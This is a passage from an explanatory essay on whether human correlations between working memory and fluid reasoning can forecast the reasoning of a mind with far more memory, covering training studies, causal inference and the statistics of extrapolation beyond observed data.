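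Frischkorn and Oberauer conclude that the flat correlations neither refute nor confirm the capacity hypothesis. The same is true of attention control, mental speed or any other proposed cause, because each could replace capacity in the formula. The item-level studies cannot show that attention control is the better explanation, though several of the papers interpret them that way.

### Attention control as the common cause

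The main rival account holds that attention control raises both memory scores and reasoning scores. Lee and Engle (2026) review the evidence for it in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*. They connect memory tasks mainly with *maintenance*, which is keeping relevant information accessible despite distraction, and reasoning more with *disengagement*, which is letting go of an idea that has failed. For example, if someone guesses a rule for the shapes in a matrix and the third row breaks it, they have to drop that rule before trying another. More memory capacity would not help them if they kept returning to the old rule.

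If memory tasks partly measure attention, people who score well on them should also do well on attention tasks that require almost no memory, and they do. In one task, a flash appears on one side of a screen and participants must look the other way. People with high memory scores are faster and more accurate at this. In another, participants heard two streams of speech and were told to ignore one, which contained their own name. People with low memory scores were more likely to notice the name. When told to monitor both streams, people with high scores noticed it more often than people with low scores. High scorers seem able to narrow or widen their attention to suit the task.

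Latent-variable studies address the link with reasoning more directly. In 1999 Engle and colleagues compared tests of simple short-term memory, in which people only repeat a list, with tests that interrupt the list with other work. Performance on the interrupted tests predicted fluid intelligence even after controlling for simple memory, with a standardised coefficient of 0.49, while simple memory did not predict it. Draheim and colleagues reported in 2021 that working memory no longer predicted fluid intelligence once they accounted for attention control.

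Burgoyne and colleagues found a smaller reduction in 2023. Taking attention control into account lowered the correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence from 0.63 to 0.40. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable shows how this could happen. If attention control correlates at c with both memory and reasoning, and they correlate with each other at r, the correlation that remains is

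(r − c²) / (1 − c²)

With r = 0.63 and c = 0.62, this gives a remaining correlation of 0.40, so the variance that memory and reasoning share falls from 40% to 16%. Attention control would then account for much of the link, but 0.40 is still larger than many correlations that psychologists take seriously.

### Objections to the attention-control account

Some evidence favours storage. *The quadratic relationship* cites studies in which simple storage tasks predicted fluid intelligence at least as well as tests of attention control when participants could not rehearse the items or group them into larger units. Rehearsal or grouping may be why simple memory did so poorly in 1999. If participants can repeat a list silently, their scores partly reflect how well they rehearse, which makes a link between storage and reasoning harder to see.

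Buehner and colleagues found in 2005 and 2006 that storage predicted reasoning. Krumm and colleagues concluded in 2009 that short-term storage accounts for the link between working memory and reasoning, rather than the executive processes that coordinate and control thought. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle reply that Buehner's attention tests covered only the ability to select relevant information and left out goal maintenance and resistance to interference. The objection is reasonable, and better tests could settle it.

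Lee and Engle's other reply is less convincing. They argue that both teams' storage measures already involve attention control, because people were processing information at the same time. On the same grounds, they count the ability to combine several pieces of information as a form of attention control. But reasoning nearly always involves holding things in mind while working on them. If that always counts as attention control, no finding about storage during reasoning could be evidence against the account.

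Removing the influence of attention control statistically is also a problem because memory may itself affect performance on attention tests. For example, a person told to look away from a flash has to keep that instruction in mind. If a larger memory makes this easier, attention scores will rise with memory capacity, and controlling for them will also remove part of the effect of memory. *The quadratic relationship* notes that psychologists have not yet established whether storage underlies control, control underlies storage, or neither.

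A third candidate is the ability to bind pieces of information together, which Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer favoured as an explanation of working memory capacity. In a matrix problem, the solver has to connect each rule with the feature it governs, to avoid applying the rule about shapes to the dots. A mind that could store more but was no better at forming these connections might remember every figure and still fail to see how they fit together. Lee and Engle hold that attention control makes binding possible, while proponents of the binding account regard binding as the basic limit on reasoning.

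### The slope for a mind with more storage

These accounts make different predictions about how well a mind would reason if it had more storage and was otherwise like a person's. But if memory and reasoning correlate at 0.63, as in the 2023 study, people one SD above average in memory will be, on average, 0.63 SDs above average in reasoning, whichever account is correct.

If storage causes the whole difference in reasoning, either directly or by improving attention control, one extra SD of storage should add 0.63 SDs of reasoning. If attention control is a separate cause that correlates at 0.62 with both memory and reasoning, and nothing else distorts the link, the gain drops to 0.40. If attention control explains the entire link, as the 2021 result suggests, extra storage adds nothing. A forecast based on the human slope would then be wrong even for a mind that held one more square than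 the average person, where the shape of the curve outside the human range doesn't matter.

Correlations among people are compatible with all of these values. Frischkorn and Oberauer therefore recommend more precise measures of individual mental processes, or experiments that change one process without changing the others.

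## Differences between people and changes within one person

A correlation between memory and reasoning describes differences between people, but a prediction about an enlarged mind is about how one mind's reasoning would change with its memory. The two relationships can have opposite signs, so adding memory to a mind could harm its reasoning even if people with more memory tend to reason better.

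### Two slopes

The *between-person slope* is how much higher one person's reasoning score is than another's, on average, for each extra unit of memory. The *within-person slope* is how much one person's reasoning score changes as their own memory score changes. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla take the squares task and a 40-item matrix test on three different days, with these invented results:

| Person | First day | Second day | Third day | Average |
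|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 squares, 11 correct | 3 squares, 10 correct | 4 squares, 9 correct | 3 squares, 10 correct |
| Ben | 3 squares, 15 correct | 4 squares, 14 correct | 5 squares, 13 correct | 4 squares, 14 correct |
| Carla | 4 squares, 19 correct | 5 squares, 18 correct | 6 squares, 17 correct | 5 squares, 18 correct |

Across the three averages, an extra square goes with four more correct answers, but within each person it goes with one fewer. This could happen if they took both tests in one sitting and extra effort on the squares left less energy for the matrices, while Carla's better attention control helped her on both. Someone who knew only the averages would use Ben's to predict that Anna scores 14 at four squares, but she scores 9. A line through all nine results has a slope of 1.5, which is wrong both for comparing people and for predicting changes within one person.

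Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation found in a whole population runs the other way within each of its groups. Here each group is one person's results. Kievit and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that the paradox is more common than psychologists usually think. They consider it most likely when someone uses data about one level, such as a population, to draw conclusions about another, such as an individual.

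Peter Molenaar (2004), in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science*, set out when it is safe to infer variation within one person over time from differences between people, or the reverse. The two match only if the process is *ergodic*. For normally distributed scores, this means everyone must follow the same statistical model, with the same averages, spreads and relations between measures, and the model must not change over time. Anna, Ben and Carla fail the first requirement because their averages differ. A growing child fails the second, and so does a mind that is given more memory.

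Even a within-person slope may reflect a common cause, such as a bad night's sleep that lowers both of Anna's scores. To find out what extra memory does, researchers have to add some and see whether reasoning improves.

### Training working memory

Apart from drugs, the usual way to try to increase someone's working memory capacity is practice. Psychologists use *transfer* to mean improvement on tasks a person did not practise. If capacity limits reasoning, and practice raises capacity, practising memory tasks should transfer to matrix problems.

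In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training working memory improved fluid intelligence. Their participants practised the dual n-back task, in which a person follows a series of positions on a screen and a series of sounds at the same time, and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. The task became harder as they improved. They trained for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while control groups did no training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the trained people did better than the controls on tests of fluid intelligence, and that more days of training went with larger gains. The trained people also improved at repeating strings of digits, but not at reading span, a standard test of working memory capacity. So the study did not clearly show that their reasoning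 improved because their working memory capacity had increased.

The groups were also very small. *Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) lists 11, 8 and 7 trained participants for the three longer courses, and rates the risk of bias as high because participants were not randomly assigned.

Others failed to repeat the result. In 2012 Chooi and Thompson trained people for 8 or 20 days. Their n-back performance rose by 34% and 44% respectively, but neither operation span nor matrix scores improved relative to the controls. In 2013 Redick and colleagues gave 24 people 20 sessions of dual n-back training and tested them on eight measures of fluid intelligence. Their average scores fell on six of the eight, although the differences from control groups were not statistically significant.

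*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2015) supported the original claim. It pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found a small but statistically significant gain in fluid intelligence. Critics replied that many of these studies had passive control groups, which wait between the two tests. People who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder on the second test, and a comparison with people who only waited would count that effort as a gain in ability. An active control group does some other demanding exercise, so its members should expect to improve too.

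Later meta-analyses covered more studies and more kinds of training. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 87 studies in 2016. *Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) covered ages three to sixteen, and *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) covered people with an average age of 60 or more. Rodas and colleagues covered healthy adults up to the age of 64. The table gives their results in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the trained group improved by half a standard deviation more than the control group.

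| Meta-analysis | Trained or very similar tasks | Other memory tasks | Reasoning or other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, passive controls | 1.88 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, active controls | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Sala and Gobet, children | not included | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Sala and colleagues, older adults | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Rodas and colleagues, adults | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

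In every row, the gains shrink as the test becomes less like the training. The last column covers only reasoning in the Melby-Lervåg and Rodas rows, and a wider set of abilities in the other two. The control group also matters. For older adults, the effect of 0.12 on other abilities drops to −0.01 in comparisons with active controls.

The evidence on control groups is not entirely consistent. Rodas and colleagues found the same gain of 0.19 on memory tasks with either type of control, and they report that the 2015 meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two. But Sala and colleagues report that a re-analysis of the 2015 data found a gain in fluid intelligence of around zero with active controls. Both reports could be right, since a difference can easily miss statistical significance in a set of only 20 studies. In any case, Rodas and colleagues found almost no gain in reasoning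 when they pooled both types.

### Longer training and delayed effects

One explanation for these results is that the training was too short. Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022), in *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, cite a review in which the median study provided only eight hours of training. They point out that people already use their memory and reasoning all day, so a few extra hours are unlikely to change either. In their own study, 112 pupils practised a varied set of memory tasks biweekly for two years, starting in ninth grade, while 113 others only took the tests at the beginning and the end.

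The trained pupils became much better at the memory tasks, but their fluid intelligence did not improve measurably. RiotIQ's *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, a forum summary of the study, reports 40 hours of training and a fluid intelligence gain of 0.08 SDs (p = 0.52). Young, in *Working memory training won't make you more intelligent*, reports that education does reliably raise intelligence scores, but it takes several hours a day over many years.

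The most important counter-example comes from younger children. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2023) studied 572 first-graders in Mainz, Germany. They randomly assigned 15 classes to half an hour of memory training a day for 25 school days, and 16 classes to their normal lessons. The trained children's working memory scores rose immediately and stayed higher. Their scores on Raven's matrices were no better shortly after the training, but were better six months later and still better after a year. The skills that improved after a delay, which also included geometry and resisting impulses, showed gains of 0.24 to 0.38 SDs after a year. Three years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

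This is better evidence than the 2008 study because it has a much larger sample, random assignment and a control group that was also learning. It is still a single experiment, and it assigned whole classes, so it had 31 independent units rather than 572. Earlier research cannot settle whether the delayed effect is typical, because only six of the studies that Sala and Gobet collected tested children again later, with a total of 249 children.

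The delay is a problem for the simplest form of the capacity hypothesis. If the children could hold more rules in mind as soon as the training ended, they should have solved more matrix problems straight away. Berger and colleagues argue that skills acquired early make later learning more productive, so the benefits of a better working memory appear gradually, over months of lessons. If they are right, an enlarged mind might reason no better at first and improve only after using its extra capacity to learn. The human correlation would then partly reflect years of learning, which enlarging an adult mind's memory would not supply.

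### Higher scores without a larger memory

Defenders of the capacity hypothesis can reasonably reply to the disappointing results that the training may not have enlarged anyone's memory. People who practise a task learn tricks for it, such as grouping digits into familiar numbers, which can raise their scores without increasing how much they can hold. If that is what happened, the training studies cannot show what increasing memory capacity would do.

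Much of the evidence fits this reply. Rodas and colleagues found a gain of 1.14 SDs on tasks similar to the trained ones but only 0.18 SDs on other memory tasks, as one would expect if most of the improvement were skill at a particular kind of task. Guye and von Bastian (2017) gave older adults 25 training sessions in an experiment with 142 participants and an active control group, and found no improvement even on untrained memory tasks. The same explanation is possible for the two-year study. Watrin and colleagues combined several tasks into a single measure of working memory, but the pupils had practised those tasks.

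Even if the gain of 0.18 SDs was a real increase in capacity, it was probably too small to test the hypothesis. Working memory and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.63 in the 2023 study described in the previous section. If storage caused that whole relation, 0.18 SDs of extra capacity would raise reasoning by 0.18 × 0.63, or 0.11 SDs. Rodas and colleagues estimated the gain in reasoning at 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.118. An effect of 0.11 is just inside that interval, so they could not rule it out even with more than 2,700 participants. They also note that a noticeable effect on fluid intelligence might require a relatively large change in working memory.

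They also checked whether reasoning improved more in the studies where memory improved more. Each extra SD of memory gain was associated with 0.135 SDs of extra reasoning gain, with a standard error of 0.228, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.58. That interval includes both zero and 0.40, the slope that would remain if attention control were a separate cause of both abilities. A slope of 0.63 is slightly outside the interval, but measurement error in the memory gains would flatten the estimated slope, so this is weak evidence against 0.63.

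The two-year study has a similar limitation. A gain of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.52 implies a standard error of about 0.12, so the true gain could be as high as 0.32. At a slope of 0.63, capacity would have to rise by about half an SD to produce a gain that large. The study is therefore evidence against the full human slope only if the pupils' capacity, as distinct from their skill at the practised tasks, grew by more than half an SD, and nobody knows whether it did.

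The reply therefore keeps the causal question open, but accepting the reply means giving up any forecast that relies on memory *scores*. Among the Australian participants described earlier, operation span correlated at 0.36 with matrix scores. If the practised tasks are related to reasoning about as strongly, people who score 1.14 SDs higher on them should score about 0.41 SDs higher on matrices. This between-person slope works for people who have not trained. Trained people improve their memory scores by the same amount and gain almost nothing in reasoning. A high memory score predicts good reasoning only in someone who got it in the usual way, and an enlarged mind would not have done so.

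### Taking memory away

Researchers cannot yet add a large amount of working memory to a person, but they can occupy part of what is there. Hagemann and colleagues used this to test the causal claim directly. They gave 60 students 18 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices while a metronome beat once a second. They randomly divided the students into four groups:

- One group had to say a random digit from 0 to 9 on every beat. This occupies what psychologists call the *central executive*, the part of working memory that directs attention.
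- A second group counted aloud from 1 to 4 over and over, which occupies the short-term store for speech.
- A third group pressed four keys in a fixed order, which occupies the short-term store for visual and spatial information.
- The control group ignored the metronome.

The students who produced random digits solved fewer problems than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. This difference explained 15% of the variance in scores. Because students were assigned at random to produce the digits, differences in motivation or schooling are unlikely to explain the result.

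A small effect could mean that the digits left most of working memory free. To check this, Hagemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 other students, replacing the matrices with three memory tests. In one, students saw a short string of letters and had to shift each letter along the alphabet, so that A, L, C became B, M, D. The four conditions now explained 32% to 48% of the variance, compared with 13% for the matrices. The researchers concluded that working memory is only one of several factors that affect reasoning.

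The experiments support an effect of working memory on reasoning and show that the two are not the same thing. But the 15% figure doesn't measure how much capacity contributes to reasoning, because students in the same group still differed in their own capacity, and the calculation counts the effects of those differences as unexplained. Explained variance also depends on the square of the difference between groups, which exaggerates the gap between the two experiments.

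A forecast needs the slope, which can be roughly estimated from the published statistics. The students who produced random digits scored about one SD lower on the matrices than the other groups, or three fewer correct answers. On the letter-shifting test, the same comparison gives a drop of about 1.6 SDs. Reasoning therefore fell by roughly two thirds of an SD for each SD of memory lost, which is close to the correlation of 0.63 between people. Only about 15 students produced digits in each experiment, so the agreement could easily be luck. The drops on the other two memory tests were smaller, at 1.1 and 1.3 SDs, but counting and key-pressing had also lowered scores on those tests, so the comparison understates the loss.

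What the students had lost is less clear. To produce random digits, a person has to remember which digits have come up recently, choose a different one and resist the urge to count. Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge that the task disrupts several processes. The result therefore fits the attention-control account at least as well as the capacity hypothesis. Counting and key-pressing, which mainly occupy storage, lowered scores on two of the memory tests but not on the matrices. This suggests that a mind with more storage but no better control of attention might gain little.

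The effect of reduced memory capacity also depends on how hard the problems are. In 2013, Rao and Baddeley ran a similar experiment with an easier version of Raven's test, in which some participants counted backwards in twos. These participants took longer than the others but did not make significantly more errors. Hagemann and colleagues suggest that people can make up for lost capacity on easy problems by working more slowly, but on hard ones they lose track of the information and give up.

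Finally, losing memory capacity may have a much larger effect than gaining the same amount. In the simple model from the previous section, someone who can hold three rules in memory solves a two-rule problem 90% of the time. Losing room for one rule would reduce that to 56%, while gaining room for one more would raise it only to 98%.

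## Extrapolation beyond the observed range

Even if extra memory improves reasoning, and psychologists have correctly measured how strongly it does so in humans, a forecast about a mind with far more memory still depends on how the relation continues beyond the human range, where nobody has measured it.

### Interpolation and hidden extrapolation

*Interpolation* is predicting an outcome at parameter values within the observed range, and *extrapolation* is predicting it outside that range. With one parameter, the boundary is easy to find. People in the coloured-squares experiment held between 1.78 and 4.89 squares, so predicting the outcome for someone who holds four is interpolation, and predicting it for someone who holds six is extrapolation.

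A forecast that uses two or more parameters can be an extrapolation even if each value is within its observed range, a problem called *hidden extrapolation*. For example, a sample of 256 people would typically include about six who are at least two standard deviations above average in memory, and about six who are at least two below average in attention control. But if the two abilities follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.62, only about one person in six million belongs to both groups. The sample would almost certainly contain nobody with this combination, yet enlarging only a machine's memory could produce it.

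In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) define the boundary of the observed range using the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. For two parameters, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a scatter plot. A new case is inside the hull if some weighted average of the observed cases matches all of its values. Tracing the whole hull would take far too long with many parameters, but King and Zeng's software searches directly for the weights, which takes seconds.

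The result depends on which parameters the researcher included. If memory were the only one, a machine that held three squares would be inside the hull, however much it differed from people in other ways. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) provides a measure of this kind of difference. It uses data on loans at six sites to estimate effects elsewhere, and calculates how much of the gap between a new place and the average site lies in directions along which the six sites did not vary. That share is 46% for Bosnia and 89% for Morocco. It could be very high for an artificial mind, because all human brains are made of neurons, so human data contain no variation in what a mind is made of.

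### The standard error of a fitted line

Statisticians have a formula for how uncertain a fitted line becomes as it extends away from the data. At a parameter value x₀, the standard error of the line's height is

σ × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line, n is the number of people, x̄ is their average on the parameter, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The first term reflects uncertainty about the line's height in the middle of the data. The second reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more farther from x̄.

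For 256 people, with the parameter measured in SDs from the average, Sxx is about 256. The standard error is σ × √(1/256 + 9/256) ≈ 0.20σ at 3 SDs, σ × √(1/256 + 100/256) ≈ 0.63σ at 10 SDs, and about 6.25σ at 100 SDs.

These errors are surprisingly small. Suppose memory and reasoning correlate at 0.5, with both measured in SDs. The slope is then 0.5, and the residual SD, σ, is √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. At 10 SDs the line predicts a reasoning score of 5, with a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 6.1. At 100 SDs it predicts 50, with an interval of about 39 to 61, which would be a very precise forecast for a mind so far outside the observed range.

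The interval is narrow because the formula assumes a straight-line relation all the way out and allows only for the chance that a different sample would have given a slightly different line. With 25,600 people, the interval at 100 SDs would shrink to between 49 and 51, even if the true relation levelled off just above the human range. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) constructs more cautious intervals, which cover a whole stretch of an extended line at once and use a multiplier that never falls as the stretch gets longer, but these also describe the uncertainty of a straight line.

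### Three curves that fit the same people

The following curves all describe the human data about equally well. In each formula, x is memory in SDs above average, and the table gives the predicted reasoning score:

| Curve | At 3 SDs | At 10 SDs | At 100 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | 1.50 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 5 × tanh(x/10) | 1.46 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.5x − 0.0005x³ | 1.49 | 4.5 | −450 |

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second curve levels off at 5. The third curve peaks at about 18 SDs and then falls.

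At 3 SDs, near the top of any ordinary sample, the curves differ by at most 0.04, while individual scores scatter around them with an SD of 0.87. That difference would be undetectable in any realistic human sample. For an 80% chance of distinguishing the line from the levelling curve at the usual significance level, a study would need about 380,000 people. Distinguishing the line from the curve that turns down would take about 3.9 million. The 14 data sets behind the correlation of 0.72 between memory and reasoning included about 3,100 people in total.

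Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. If the human range is a short stretch of a much longer curve, a straight line will fit the human data well whatever the curve does later, so the good fit is not evidence that the line continues. This weakens the objection that the third curve is contrived and that the line is preferable because it is simpler.

King and Zeng similarly note that a researcher can check the shape of a relation only in or near the data, while a linear model gives predictions at any distance from the data. If one more year of education raises someone's income by $1,000, the model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. They argue that looking for a better model does not help in such cases without better data, a better theory or a different question.

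### How far is too far

King and Zeng also prove that the possible disagreement between models grows with distance from the data. Take two models that make the same prediction at some point in the middle of the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes that each one reaches. At a distance d from that point, each prediction can have moved by at most its steepest slope times d. If the two moved in opposite directions, they would differ by

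(L₁ + L₂) × d

This is an upper limit, and the models may disagree much less. The straight line and the levelling curve both have a steepest slope of 0.5, so the limit at 10 SDs is 10 points, but they differ by 1.2. At 100 SDs, the limit is 100 points and the difference is 45.

To measure distance across several parameters, King and Zeng take the difference between the new case and an observed case on each parameter, divide it by the range of that parameter in the data, and average the results. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30% of a parameter's range. The researcher then counts the observed cases whose distance from the new one is roughly no more than the average distance between two cases in the data. If there are few or none, the answer will depend mostly on the choice of model.

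King and Zeng applied both tests to a common question in political science, the effect of democracy. Changing Hungary to a full democracy in 1989 is inside the convex hull, and about a quarter of the data is near it. The same change for Saudi Arabia in 1996 is outside the hull and has almost no data near it, because no democracy in the records resembled Saudi Arabia in other respects. When they switched every autocracy to a full democracy and vice versa, 71.6% of the 5,814 cases (each one country in one year) fell outside the hull. Researchers had been asking such questions for decades, but they found little discussion of the problem.

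In the coloured-squares data, a mind that held six squares would be 0.36 of the range away from the best performer, slightly outside the hull. A mind that held 3,160 squares would be about 1,015 times the range away, and any distance greater than the range is enough to show that a case is outside the hull.

### Bounds instead of a single prediction

Instead of choosing one curve, a forecaster can state a limit on how sharply the relation bends and work out the range of outcomes that the limit allows. Suppose the relation has a slope of 0.5 at the human average, and the slope changes by at most k for each extra SD of memory. The score at x must then be between 0.5x − kx²/2 and 0.5x + kx²/2. Two choices of k give these ranges:

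| Largest change in slope per SD | At 3 SDs | At 10 SDs | At 100 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 4 to 6 | −50 to 150 |
| 0.04 | 1.32 to 1.68 | 3 to 7 | −150 to 250 |

With a limit of 0.04, the forecast for 10 SDs is still useful. The score could be anywhere from 3 to 7, but even 3 is well above the 1.5 or so predicted for people at 3 SDs. At 100 SDs, the range is too wide to show whether the mind would reason better or worse than people do.

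The bounds are only as reliable as the limit. The levelling curve bends more sharply than the limit of 0.02 allows, and its score of 3.8 at 10 SDs is outside the range of 4 to 6. The curve that turns down exceeds the limit of 0.04 beyond about 13 SDs, so its score of −450 is also outside the range.

If we instead assume that extra memory never harms reasoning and that each extra SD helps no more than the one before, the score at 100 SDs must be between about 1.5 and 50. These bounds establish the direction of the effect but leave its size very uncertain.

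Ideally, the limit would come from the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose a way to do this by assuming that the relation is no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it, so the steepest and shallowest slopes in the data also bound the slope beyond. This can go wrong, as with the levelling curve, whose slope varies only from 0.46 to 0.50 between −3 and 3 SDs. Continuing from 3 SDs at those slopes gives a range of 4.7 to 5.0 at 10 SDs, but the true value is 3.8. Their method can also use the rate at which the slope changes, which gives 4.0 to 5.3 and still misses the true value. Pfister and Bühlmann make clear that the bounds hold only if the assumption does. It fails here because most of the levelling off happens outside the observed range, which is the possibility that worries a forecaster.

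Extrapolation requires assumptions, however sophisticated the statistical method. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews recent work and starts from the principle that there is no information in regions without data, so every guarantee about them needs further assumptions. Flexible machine-learning models, such as neural networks, assume very little about the process that produced the data. This helps them interpolate but makes their predictions arbitrary where data are missing.

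The review recommends *extreme value theory*, which uses the largest observations in a sample to estimate the chance of still larger ones. It suits estimates of how high a river might rise in a flood worse than any on record, because such a flood comes from the same process as the smaller ones. Psychologists could use it to estimate the best memory among a billion people from a much smaller sample. But an engineered mind is not drawn from the human population, so the theory gives no reason to expect such a mind to follow the human pattern.

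### The 2156 Olympics

A well-known forecast about sprinting shows these problems in real data. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (*Nature*, 2004), Tatem, Guerra and colleagues predicted that women might run the Olympic 100 metres faster than men for the first time in 2156. They fitted a straight line to each sex's winning times over the previous century and found no evidence that more complicated curves fitted better. The women's line fell faster than the men's, reaching 8.079 seconds at the 2156 Games, against 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the first Games at which women would be faster ran from 2064 to 2788.

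The authors may not have been entirely serious. HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters* reports that Tatem acknowledged the study was a back-of-the-envelope exercise that grew out of a conversation during work on malaria in Kenya. But in the University of Southampton's *women tracking men* (2004), his co-author Peter Atkinson said the trends showed no sign of tailing off, though he called the prediction uncertain.

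*The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, a Calling Bullshit case study in misleading statistics, reprints a reply by Kenneth Rice, who pointed out that the same analysis predicts finishing times below zero seconds in about 2636. The women's line falls by about 0.017 seconds a year, so the 8.079 seconds predicted for 2156 would reach zero 480 years later. The interval for the year when women first run a faster winning time than men extends 152 years past 2636. Calling Bullshit also ran the model backwards to the first ancient Games in 776 BC, where it gives a winning time of 40 seconds, which is a brisk walking pace.

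Another reader replied that improvement should slow down, because each training session athletes add to their week helps less than the one before. Averaging each year's ten best times, instead of using one Olympic result every four years, also made the curve visible.

Calling Bullshit reports that the results of the next three Games all fell within the lines' original confidence intervals. However, the women's times were well above their line, and refitting it delayed the predicted crossing by more than eighty years. For 2024, the original lines predicted 9.55 seconds for men and 10.30 for women, but the winners took 9.78 and 10.72.

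Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, shows that the gap between men's and women's world records had essentially stopped narrowing in the 1980s, long before the 2004 forecast. Across the Olympic running events he compared, the gap averaged 10.2% in 1990 and 11.2% in 2024. He also criticises a 1992 forecast in *Nature* that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998. That forecast assumed that speed rises in a straight line, while the 2004 forecast assumed that time falls in a straight line. Rohrer notes that these assumptions cannot both be true. If a sprinter's average speed rises from 9 to 10 to 11 metres a second, the time for 100 metres falls from 11.1 to 10.0 to 9.1 seconds, so equal increases in speed produce unequal decreases in time. The forecast therefore depends on whether the straight line is fitted to speed or to time.

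A curve with a limit leads to the opposite conclusion about the sexes. Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games*, assumed that winning times approach a limit and estimated it at 8.28 seconds for men and 9.72 for women, which implies that women would never overtake men. Shortly before the 2012 London Games, he predicted a men's winning time of 9.63 seconds, give or take 0.13, and Usain Bolt won in 9.63. But the straight line gave 9.69 for the same race, so his accurate prediction is little evidence for one shape over the other. The women's limit is also poorly established, because Radicchi had only 19 women's results and an unrealistic limit also fitted them well.

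### When a long extrapolation is reasonable

Extrapolation can still be legitimate. Every prediction goes beyond the data in some respect, if only because the new case comes later than the old ones. Even with one parameter, the next person has a 2 in 257 chance of scoring above or below everyone in a sample of 256, and the chance of falling outside the sample's convex hull generally grows as researchers add parameters. King and Zeng accept that an extrapolation may be worth making if the question is important enough and the researcher knows how much the answer depends on the model.

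A known mechanism can justify extrapolating much further. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket into space. They note that the rocket is far outside the conditions of the experiment, but the laws of physics still describe how the quantities are related. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast this with predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial in adults, where nobody fully understands the mechanism. Similarly, Engelke and colleagues report that AI models trained on past weather do worse than physical models at forecasting record-breaking events.

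Partial knowledge can help, even without a full theory. A race cannot take less than zero seconds, so falling sprint times cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. The 40-item maximum rules out a straight line for matrix scores in the same way.

The capacity hypothesis could provide a mechanism for reasoning. In the simplest model that Frischkorn and Oberauer simulated, success depends on the gap between a mind's capacity and the number of rules in a problem, however large those numbers are. Under this model, a mind that could hold 3,000 rules would solve 3,000-rule problems just over half the time, and almost every problem with noticeably fewer rules. If psychologists confirmed the model and had reason to think that no other limit would apply first, they could forecast far beyond the human range without extending a line fitted to test scores. Studies of matrix problems have not yet confirmed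 the model even for people.

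## Nonlinear dose-response

Pharmacologists and toxicologists often have to predict the effect of a dose that nobody has tested. They use a *dose-response curve*, which shows how the size of an effect changes with the amount of its cause. If we treat working memory capacity as the dose and reasoning ability as the response, predicting how well a mind with more working memory than any human would reason is the same kind of problem. Researchers have sometimes been able to measure afterwards how wrong their predictions about drugs were.

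### Five shapes

Suppose a researcher tests only doses of 4, 5 and 6 units. The table gives an invented example of each common shape of dose-response curve, where D is the dose. All five examples have an effect of 50 at a dose of 5. In the threshold and hormesis rows, the effect is a harm, so a negative number is a benefit.

| Shape | Formula | Effect at 4, 5 and 6 | At 1 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
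| Linear without threshold | 10D | 40, 50, 60 | 10 | 200 |
| Threshold | 0 up to a dose of 3, then 25(D − 3) | 25, 50, 75 | 0 | 425 |
| Hormesis | 5D² − 15D | 20, 50, 90 | −10 | 1,700 |
| Saturating | 100D / (5 + D) | 44, 50, 55 | 17 | 80 |
| Inverted U | 15D − D² | 44, 50, 54 | 14 | −100 |

In the linear case, every unit of the dose adds the same amount to the effect, starting with the first. The researcher sees a straight line, and extending it gives the right answer at any dose. But the researcher could still wrongly conclude that low doses do nothing if a follow-up study at a dose of 1 is too small to detect the effect of 10.

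If there is a threshold, a dose does no harm until it reaches a certain level. The researcher sees harm rise steadily between doses of 4 and 6. Someone who assumes that a dose of zero does no harm, and draws a straight line from there to the harm of 50 at a dose of 5, will predict a harm of 10 at a dose of 1, where there is none. A researcher who tested only doses below 3 would find no harm and might wrongly conclude that higher doses were safe too.

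In *hormesis*, a low dose helps and a high dose harms. The researcher again sees only rising harm. The same line from zero predicts a harm of 10 at a dose of 1, but the true effect is a benefit of 10.

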